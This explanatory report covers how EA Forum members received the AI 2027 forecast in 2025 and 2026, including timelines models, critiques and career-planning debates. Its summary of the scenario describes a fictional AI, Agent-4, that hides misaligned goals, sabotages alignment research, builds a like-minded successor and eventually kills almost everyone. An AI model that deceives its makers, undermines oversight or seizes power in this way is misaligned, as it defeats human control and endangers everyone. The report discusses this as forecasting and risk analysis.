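# How the EA Forum received the AI 2027 scenario, April to May 2025

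## What did AI 2027 forecast, and where did the EA Forum discuss it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of doing the most good, and many plan their careers and donations around this. Its main discussion site is the EA Forum, where members post essays, research and news. A post's karma is the total of its readers' votes, weighted by each voter's standing on the Forum. AI is a major subject there, and users often argue about timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some milestone. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most or all intellectual work, though definitions vary.

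On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Eight days later, Manuel Allgaier copied much of it to the EA Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, as a linkpost (a post that points to something on another site).

The scenario has five authors. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated the rise of chatbots and US limits on chip exports to China. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander, a well-known blogger, joined part-time to make the text readable. Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 in an August 2026 podcast interview,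 AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He credited Kokotajlo with the overall vision and Dean with the forecasts of computing power and security.

### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever firm leads the field. In 2025, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its models speed up algorithmic progress by 50%, so a week of research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. Agent-2, its January 2027 model, triples the pace.

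In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The theft closes much of the gap between OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and gives both countries a reason to cut corners on safety. The American government, which had been little involved with OpenBrain, begins to work more closely with it. Later models take over the research, each helping to build the next. Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its makers, and it hides them. OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is sabotaging research into AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), and someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to slow down.

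The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its goals. Officials hand the successor more and more decisions because it is so capable. Robots build more robots, and in 2030, once the AI can survive without people, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses a lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. The switch works, although nobody at the company can be sure of it at the time. The aligned American AI then makes a deal with a misaligned Chinese one.

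Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not make the necessary geopolitics believable. They kept the slowdown ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly because a single ending would have made them seem surer of disaster than they were. He said they wrote roughly what they thought most likely about timing, misalignment and government involvement, but knew that many details were improbable. These included the exact goals they gave the AI, which he recalled thinking had a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

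### What the year 2027 meant

AI 2027 depicts "something like our mode", and its authors' medians were somewhat later, according to a footnote in the text that Allgaier copied to the Forum. The mode of a forecast is the single most likely date, while the median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and still put most of the probability on later years, because there are many of them.

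*Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's April 2025 launch post, explains why the scenario is set in 2027. When the project began, that was Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves AI. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other members, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

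AI 2027 separately estimates the pace of progress within 2027, when its AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. One year was roughly the authors' median guess for how long this would take, but they thought it could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. They considered their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded, since it mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

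### How the timelines model works

Several forecasts support the scenario. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), with contributions from the forecasting company FutureSearch, mattered most to the argument over dates. It forecasts when the first superhuman coder will arrive, an earlier milestone than AGI. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times faster than a company's best engineer, and uses so little computing power that the company can run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its total.

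The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and records which ones an AI completes. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a given rate. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, but every three and a half months since 2024, based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

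They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central figure was ten years. He thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best people, and raised the figure to allow for the difference between that and METR's tasks and timings. Ten years is about 20,000 working hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon of a quarter of an hour. The number of doublings is therefore

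log₂(80,000) ≈ 16.3.

At a constant pace these take 16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months, which from March 2025 leads to the spring of 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The times then form a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months.

That leads to the spring of 2028. The two curves have the same starting point and threshold, so the three-year difference between their dates comes only from their shape. Lifland gave each curve a 45% probability and left 10% for a trend that slows down; Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Their main reason for expecting shorter doublings was that a person seems to need fewer new skills to move from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. They did not know whether this would hold for AI.

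The threshold matters less than one might expect. Jurkovic used a far lower one of a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours. Reaching it takes only ten doublings, or 45 months at a constant pace and 29 months on the faster curve.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI in-house than they release. Finally, it shortens the remaining wait to account for AI helping with AI research along the way. The simulation repeats the calculation many times, drawing most inputs from ranges.

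The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks that people have worked on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it; a simple curve fitted to past scores pointed to 2026. They then added up the months needed to get from there to real work at an AI company, such as handling large codebases, working without ready-made tests and managing several projects at once. Most of these estimates are based on judgement, and the forecasters acknowledged that they had less data for them.

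In April 2025, their median dates for the superhuman coder were as follows. The last column allows for influences outside both models, such as geopolitics.

| Forecaster | Time horizon | Benchmarks and gaps | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | – | 2032 | 2033 |

The ranges around these dates were wide. Lifland's 80% interval in the last column ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* was the version first posted to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research. It has the same overall medians, so anyone who read beyond the title in April could see the later dates. Critics soon found flaws in the model, and Lifland revised it on 7 May.

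### The linkpost and its thread

Allgaier published his linkpost on the morning of 11 April. He called the scenario the best-researched report he knew of on a plausible AGI risk, and encouraged readers to share it with newcomers and sceptics. He also asked for good critiques and for readers' views on how plausible the story and its dates were.

Vasco Grilo was the only reader who replied publicly, recommending a critical post from elsewhere and offering to bet against short timelines. The thread's other two comments are Allgaier's repeated request for critiques and a summary that the Forum's software generated automatically.

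The linkpost received a modest 51 karma, which put it outside the Forum's top fifty posts of April 2025. The post ranked 51st that month, Deena Mousa's *Big if true*, on three health interventions, had 63. A member's reflections on a military career, posted the day before the linkpost, reached 212.

AI 2027 appeared on LessWrong, a neighbouring forum with a large AI safety readership, on the day it was published, and the post had 42 comments by the next day. Readers questioned the chip forecasts, asked why Agent-4 would let itself be caught, and disputed the claim that AI agents already coded at the level of a weak professional. The authors joined the discussion, and one was inclined to concede the last point. When the linkpost appeared on the EA Forum, people who wanted to argue with Kokotajlo or Lifland had already had eight days to do so on LessWrong. The linkpost also directed readers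 elsewhere for further discussion, so the thin thread beneath it is weak evidence that Forum members were indifferent.

### Other threads

The scenario also came up in posts on other subjects. Holly Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* mentioned it as an outreach tool two days before the linkpost appeared. The newsletter *AISN #51*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, included a section on it. Another post surveyed its reception on Chinese-language platforms, where most of the coverage the writers found had drawn little engagement. A long post arguing against expecting human-level AI by 2030 listed it as one statement of what the writer saw as the mainstream EA view.

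Other posts discussed the same dates or the same alternatives. Benjamin Todd summarised expert forecasts about AGI, and another member wrote up a podcast on timelines by the research group Epoch AI. *Slopworld 2035* was about the dangers of mediocre AI. One linkpost was to an interview with the AI researcher François Chollet on why large language models would not scale to AGI, and another was to an essay on the philosopher Toby Ord's website about how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer.

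| Date (2025) | Post | Names AI 2027? | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | *Enough about AI timelines* | Yes | 139 | 35 |
| 9 April | Todd on expert forecasts | Not established | 25 | 0 |
| 11 April | Allgaier's linkpost | Yes | 51 | 3 |
| 12 April | Summary of Epoch AI's podcast | Not established | 36 | 6 |
| 14 April | *Slopworld 2035* | Not established | 90 | 1 |
| 15 April | *AISN #51* | Yes | 8 | 1 |
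| 15 April | Chollet interview | Not established | 6 | 2 |
| After 18 April | Survey of Chinese-language reception | Yes | 14 | 0 |
| 8 May | Ord's essay on success rates | Not established | 6 | 0 |

People can vote on a post long after it appears, so these karma totals are not a record of opinion in April and May. Later changes can be small, though. The *AI 2027* linkpost still had 51 karma in July 2026, and the most popular post of May 2025 rose only from 353 to 361 between two later counts. The Forum weights votes and subtracts downvotes, so 51 karma does not mean that 51 readers approved. Karma also doesn't distinguish people who believed the forecast from people who were glad that someone had shared it. Most readers of any forum never comment, and many members must have read the scenario on its own website, which had almost a million visitors within a few weeks.

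Comment counts are a better guide to where members chose to argue. The post in which Elmore told members that they already knew enough about timelines to act drew 35 comments, while the other eight posts in the table drew 13 in total.

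## Why did some Forum writers doubt the dates, and how have their arguments fared?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, made the fullest case for late dates to reach the Forum that spring, in an essay that a member linkposted. His median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home, in about 20 years, and he gave roughly a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He wrote that most people would call even that aggressive, but that in the AI field, timelines of one to ten years, like those in AI 2027, had become the default that others had to argue against.

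### Erdil's revenue trend

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil looked for a trend in the AI industry's revenue. He assumed this would reach $20 trillion a year once AI had automated all remote work. Wages make up around 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of those wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

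He then extended the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The world spent about $100 billion on its chips in 2024. Growing from there to $20 trillion means multiplying by 200, which takes

log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 doublings.

Revenue that doubles every year gets there in seven or eight years, which matches Erdil's own extrapolation.

Erdil did not expect growth to hold up that long. Since early 2023 Nvidia had added a fairly steady $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that constant rate it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic, but he took the steady additions as a sign that growth was already slowing. He also pointed to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. In his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.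 Each doubling therefore takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and if the first takes a year, reaching $20 trillion takes roughly three decades. The faster curve in AI 2027's timelines model has the growth rate rising instead.

The figure of 20 years came from a separate estimate of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents had begun to do. Erdil expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that evolution had prepared the human brain for. He therefore thought AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaced. On current price trends, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second in 20 years' time, around ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. Nvidia's data-centre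 chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024.

One commenter objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies put into AI, not how much work they get out of it. This commenter had looked for evidence that recent AI systems were automating labour and found very little. In one study of customer support, AI helped new staff but seemed to distract the best ones. Another reader thought the chip trend had lasted because manufacturers had switched production to AI customers, and expected it to break between 2027 and 2033.

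AI companies' own sales are a better measure of output, because customers are paying for what the AI does. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that Anthropic's total revenue had continued to grow tenfold a year, into the range of $10 billion. That is far faster than Erdil's curve, but it is one company's growth from a small base, and $10 billion is about one two-thousandth of his threshold. At tenfold a year, revenue would reach the threshold in a little over three years. The actual timing depends almost entirely on when growth slows, which the 2026 figures don't show.

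### Can AI speed up its own development?

The member who linkposted Erdil's essay thought the most important disagreement was over a software-only singularity, which is runaway progress in which AI improves its own software without matching growth in computing hardware. AI 2027 depends on something close to it, since its AIs go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

Erdil doubted it, partly because research is messy work and he saw no reason why AI should master it much earlier than other remote work. Progress also requires experiments, which use computing power and data. A company that added millions of AI researchers without adding chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. Finally, many important software improvements seem to work only at large scale, so nobody can find them with small experiments.

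He admitted that these arguments were not very strong. He gave about a 10% chance that, in the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He found a wider economic explosion quite plausible, but only after AI had automated much of the economy. Until then, he expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress.

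That last expectation has fared badly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Much of the economy had not yet been automated. However, 1.7 is still far from tenfold, and Erdil's decade has more than eight years left.

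His point about messy work has held up better. METR's tasks are clearly specified, unlike much of the work inside companies. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks. The gap did not seem to be growing quickly, though.

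The argument about bottlenecks is still unresolved. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* series argues that even after AI automates research, limits on how much work can be done in parallel could delay a singularity.

### Fodor on benchmarks and adoption

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, had been criticising EA views on AI timelines since 2018. His post that spring cited AI 2027 as an example of the views he opposed, but mainly responded to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. They argued that AI's total research effort was growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. Fodor called the comparison unfair because it included AI's gains from better hardware and software but counted human researchers only by number, even though their tools also improve every year.

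He also rejected the inference from benchmark scores to general ability. Psychologists check whether a test predicts performance on anything else before they rely on it, but few people had done this for AI benchmarks. Models often failed on harder or altered versions of the same questions, and training data sometimes contained the answers. On one set of new mathematics problems, the best model scored 25% and all the others less than 5%. Fodor knew of no case in which a large language model had significantly sped up scientific research. In a survey of 11 occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, adopting such models had changed earnings and hours by less than 1%. He expected the models' effects to develop over decades.

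One of the essay's authors replied in the comments, conceding that short timelines looked less likely to him than they had six months or a year earlier. He put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at about 40%. He also conceded that benchmark scores did not necessarily carry over to real work, and gave an example. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work almost instantly, the other four fifths still take as long as before, so the researcher gets at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much done. But he defended extending trends that had already lasted through a hundred-million-fold increase in training compute. He also denied that the essay forecast AGI by 2030, saying its main claim was that AI could greatly speed up technological progress once its contribution to research matched that of humans.

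Fodor's remark about scientific research has held up poorly in at least one field. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI was significantly speeding up AI research by late 2026.

His broader point about benchmarks has held up better. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks. The horizon on companies' internal work is shorter than on METR's tasks, so the same AI's time horizon can differ by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of work. The rapid sales of coding agents do not fit the claim that adoption takes decades, but programming may be a poor guide to other occupations.

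### Hidden assumptions and an offer to bet

Some critics thought the calculations mattered less than they appeared to. In the comments on *Enough about AI timelines*, a member called Matrice Jacobine relayed a complaint by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist that AI 2027 and earlier forecasts rest on a few crucial assumptions, such as that Moore's law will continue or that a software intelligence explosion is possible. According to nostalgebraist, forecasters then spend great effort on secondary estimates that barely change the answer. Jacobine concluded that people should study the assumptions themselves.

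AI 2027's timelines model partly supports this, since changing only the shape of its curve moves the date by three years. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to a similar view of their later model, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said that people disagreed strongly about how far the trend would accelerate, which could lead to vastly different predictions, and that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would amount to automating coding. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

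The critical post that Vasco Grilo recommended under the AI 2027 linkpost was also by nostalgebraist. Grilo offered a bet there of up to $10,000. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone or make money worthless gains nothing from winning such a bet afterwards, so the sceptic usually pays at once and the believer pays back more later if the world has carried on as normal. For the believer, this works much like a loan. Grilo accepted that a bank might offer better terms, but argued that people should then borrow from the bank until another loan was no longer worthwhile, and take his bet as well. He also accepted that betting would not work for people certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, a view he considered extreme. Nobody in the thread took up the offer.

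### titotal's critique of the model

The most detailed criticism came after the first wave of discussion. On 19 June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who posts under that name, published a long examination of the timelines model and its code. Its best-known finding concerns the accelerating curve, whose doublings start at 4.5 months and shrink by 10% each time. After t months, the horizon is

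15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

As t approaches 45, the bracket approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit. If t is counted in months from March 2025, this happens in December 2028. The starting horizon only multiplies the result, so changing it does not move that date.

A Reddit user had tested this by setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. Starting 60 billion times lower adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant pace but take about eight months on the accelerating curve. On that curve, AI that could do almost nothing would reach the ten-year threshold nearly as soon as the AI of 2025.

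An infinite horizon is not absurd in itself. titotal accepted that the curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it over other curves. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that he expects AI eventually to beat the best people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. A trend that reaches infinity must at some point grow faster than an exponential. He also thinks that someone who can do a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one. These are reasons to expect acceleration at some stage, but they do not establish that it had begun in 2025, or that each doubling should take exactly 10% less time than the one before.

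titotal showed how little the data could settle by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's measurements. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. Other problems were specific to the model:

- The "exponential" option also accelerated, because the model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve.
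- Run backwards, that speed-up implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.
- The second method presented a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
- A graph that the scenario's authors had shared widely did not come from the model at all.

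Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. They agreed it might be better to remove RE-Bench from the model. They still defended using judgement where data were missing, and called their forecast the least bad one available. A reader on LessWrong answered that the intuitions of good forecasters are evidence, but of a different kind from a trend backed by solid data.

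The two authors also stood by their central claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for its two methods, and still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland said the chance stayed above 10% even without any built-in acceleration. He first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited his reply to say it plausibly would. A year later, he told AXRP that titotal had made good points but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He also credited Peter Johnson, who had pointed out problems earlier without writing a long post.

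titotal had shown that the model could not support a precise date. That is different from showing that the date was wrong, and titotal offered no alternative forecast.

### The forecast in late 2026

The authors moved their dates later, then earlier again. In the table below, an automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, is AI that the company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

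| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo explained that new models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure based largely on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. They had put AI's contribution to the speed of research, which matters most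 to the story, at only 17% of what the scenario predicted.

This changed within months because of METR's report on Anthropic. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Most of their simpler extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027, and one, based on how much researchers said AI sped up their work, pointed to mid-2028.

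The same update also supports titotal's low opinion of such models. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' newer model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The model's forecast was too slow, whereas the critics in 2025 had feared that the forecasts were too fast.

Other observers moved in the same direction. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported on experts who thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten but worried that some people were overreacting to a single report. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development.

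## Did short timelines give people reason to change their careers and projects?

Short timelines were already changing plans in effective altruism before AI 2027 appeared. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 while still covering many other causes. On 20 March, two weeks before the scenario came out, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

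80,000 Hours had come to think that AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Bowerman cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of the limits to scaling, and the views of insiders at AI companies. The organisation would keep its old articles online but do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. Bowerman suggested that readers check whether their plans fitted their best-guess timelines, and consider work that would have an impact sooner. He added that not everyone trying to do good should work on AI.

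Many readers disliked the change. Rockwell, a forum member, wanted a separate organisation for AGI, arguing that nobody could quickly rebuild a trusted careers service that covered many causes. Rockwell also argued that if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale) was five years away, people working on nuclear risks and pandemics needed to do their best work immediately. Another member, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but thought central EA organisations should not commit to one cause. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the decision was about existing staff and an existing website that did not reflect how urgent the organisation thought AI was.

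untanglerfish asked for a public commitment to return to the broader focus if short timelines proved wrong, for instance if models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. Bowerman had promised only to look for signs that the strategy was failing and to revisit its goals after 2025.

### Elmore's case against constant replanning

80,000 Hours was responding to a change in timelines that had built up over five years. Holly Elmore was more concerned with people who changed course at every new forecast. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she argued that the danger had been clear for at least two years and that most new estimates should not affect a good plan. If every small update mattered to a project, the project was "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place".

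Her example was a project that might peak in 2029. She saw people drop such projects and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse, since people would otherwise have chosen them first. In her view they were treating the median date for AGI as a deadline. But AGI could easily come later, so a project that peaks after the median can still matter, and most projects achieve something before they peak. A fairer estimate multiplies what the project would achieve each year by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, and adds up the results.

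Elmore later explained that PauseAI had inspired the example. Some people there thought that protests took too long and that the group should just try to go viral on social media. She had also met people who thought short timelines obviously ruled out a PhD. She argued that a PhD student has some authority, a flexible job and a student population to organise, so the benefits start before graduation. These cases are anecdotes, and she did not connect them to AI 2027. When a commenter pointed out that the scenario contained far more than a date, she said she had tried to exempt it from her criticism.

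Commenters mostly accepted her point about small updates. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that people should not adjust their plans from month to month, but he thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people in EA to reassess their work. For example, he thought general movement building had become less attractive than direct work on AI.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought it mattered whether AGI was two, five or 20 years away, or much further off, but that finer distinctions often didn't matter. He thought the evidence was too weak to justify much more than giving each possibility a decent probability and shifting the weights a little. By this standard, the move in Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028 should have changed few plans, but the gap between his dates and Erdil's 20 years is large enough to matter. Vasco Grilo similarly objected that Elmore's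 argument applied only to small disagreements.

The reply with the most karma came from a member called tlevin, who agreed that people planned too much around a single median year. They should use a distribution, meaning a range of dates with a probability for each. But tlevin denied that everyone already knew enough, and listed decisions that better estimates would improve:

- Someone considering graduate school has to weigh the training against the cost of being away while others make the most important decisions about AI.
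- Donors have several reasons to save their money and give later, but these become much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away.
- Technical safety research on current models is worth more if the first transformative systems resemble them.

Elmore conceded to Todd that planning an individual career was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, but she thought timelines mattered less for choosing which interventions to support.

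### Is it worth building skills first?

Todd also thought that many people should be on paths that build their influence into the 2030s, even though this might be too late. Investing in skills, organisations or movements could give them about ten times as much leverage. He did not write out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that direct work now achieves 1 unit of good whenever AGI comes. Building skills first achieves 10 units if there is enough time and nothing if AGI comes too soon, which has probability p. Building skills is the better choice when

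10 × (1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.9.

At even odds it achieves 5 units on average, against 1 for direct work.

A first-year university student later published a similar calculation on the Forum, with invented payoffs. Rushing into technical research achieves 5 units if AGI comes soon and 2 if it comes later, while studying first achieves 0 or 50. The two choices are equal when

5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 48/53 ≈ 0.91.

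In both calculations, p is the chance that AGI arrives before the investment pays off, so it depends on how long the investment takes. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. Someone who accepted that forecast, treated the milestone as the cut-off and needed until 2030 to build skills would have put p at about one half. AI 2027's supporting forecast was therefore no reason to abandon a five-year investment that really would multiply a person's impact by ten.

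Few people can know that their multiplier is ten, though. If it is only two, direct work wins as soon as p exceeds 50%. The calculation also assumes that work is equally valuable whether AGI comes early or late. One member argued in 2026 that it is worth more if AGI comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the risks will be greater, and it is easier to design work for a world that resembles the present. If direct work counts w times as much when AGI comes too soon, and building skills multiplies later impact by m, the break-even probability becomes

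p = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + w).

| Multiplier from building skills | Break-even p if early and late work count equally | Break-even p if work counts three times as much when AGI comes soon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% |

The calculation also leaves out what Elmore's PhD student achieves while still studying, which favours building skills, and what people learn from direct work, which favours starting at once. It treats one person in isolation, although the best choice depends partly on what everyone else is doing. If most people in a field are rushing, someone with a longer plan may add more.

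The probabilities have also changed. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecasts give roughly an even chance of full white-collar automation before 2028. For someone starting a five-year investment in November 2026, p, the chance that automation arrives before the investment is complete, is even higher because the period runs until late 2031. A tenfold multiplier could still justify the investment, but a threefold one may not.

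### Should anyone base life decisions on a weak model?

In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* argued that AI 2027's timelines model was a poor source for the probability that any such calculation needs. At the end of the post, titotal was most opposed to people taking "shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", which titotal had seen happen with AI 2027. The post gives no details of these cases. titotal advises plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and warns against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong.

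In the comments, Ben West asked which less shoddy models he should base his life decisions on. Gregory Lewis thought West had quoted titotal too selectively, and suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving AI 2027's modeling very little weight.

Another commenter, JWS, argued that a formal model can be worse than none. JWS noted that the economist Paul Samuelson had predicted that Soviet output would overtake America's, and that politicians had justified austerity in Europe with an economics paper that turned out to contain a spreadsheet error. JWS added that people can also make decisions from common sense or from the best available explanation of events. West replied that he had used "model" loosely, to include intuitions, and that people should compare their intuitions with AI 2027 instead of assuming the intuitions were better.

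Lifland said he basically agreed with titotal's advice on robust plans, if it meant that long timelines were plausible and that people should, with some exceptions, avoid things that would go badly wrong if AGI came late. But he thought it was hard to find a robust plan without at least a vague idea of how likely different outcomes were, and he noted that titotal had not said how likely AGI was by 2030.

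A member interested in AI governance defended acting on flawed forecasts in a separate post. The writer praised titotal's technical work but thought far more people were underreacting to AI than overreacting. The writer considered saving less for a few years or delaying having children a fair hedge against transformative AI, and thought a talented student who left university to work on AI safety would probably be fine even if AGI came late. The post also argued that staying in one's current job is a bet about the future, and that in AI governance the best plans for short and long timelines might differ so much that no robust plan exists. The writer knew people in governance whose career decisions short timelines had influenced, but as far as the writer knew, none had relied on AI 2027 alone.

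The two sides were closer on practical advice than they sounded. titotal wanted people to avoid plans that depend on one forecast, and the defender's examples were mostly choices people could later reverse. Neither gave evidence of how many people had changed their lives because of AI 2027.

### Ord on planning without a date

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people can plan without finding the right timeline model. He noted that even forecasters known for short timelines are very uncertain. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. Because informed people disagree so much, he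 thought everyone should take the whole range seriously, preparing for early arrival while also using the opportunities that a late one would bring.

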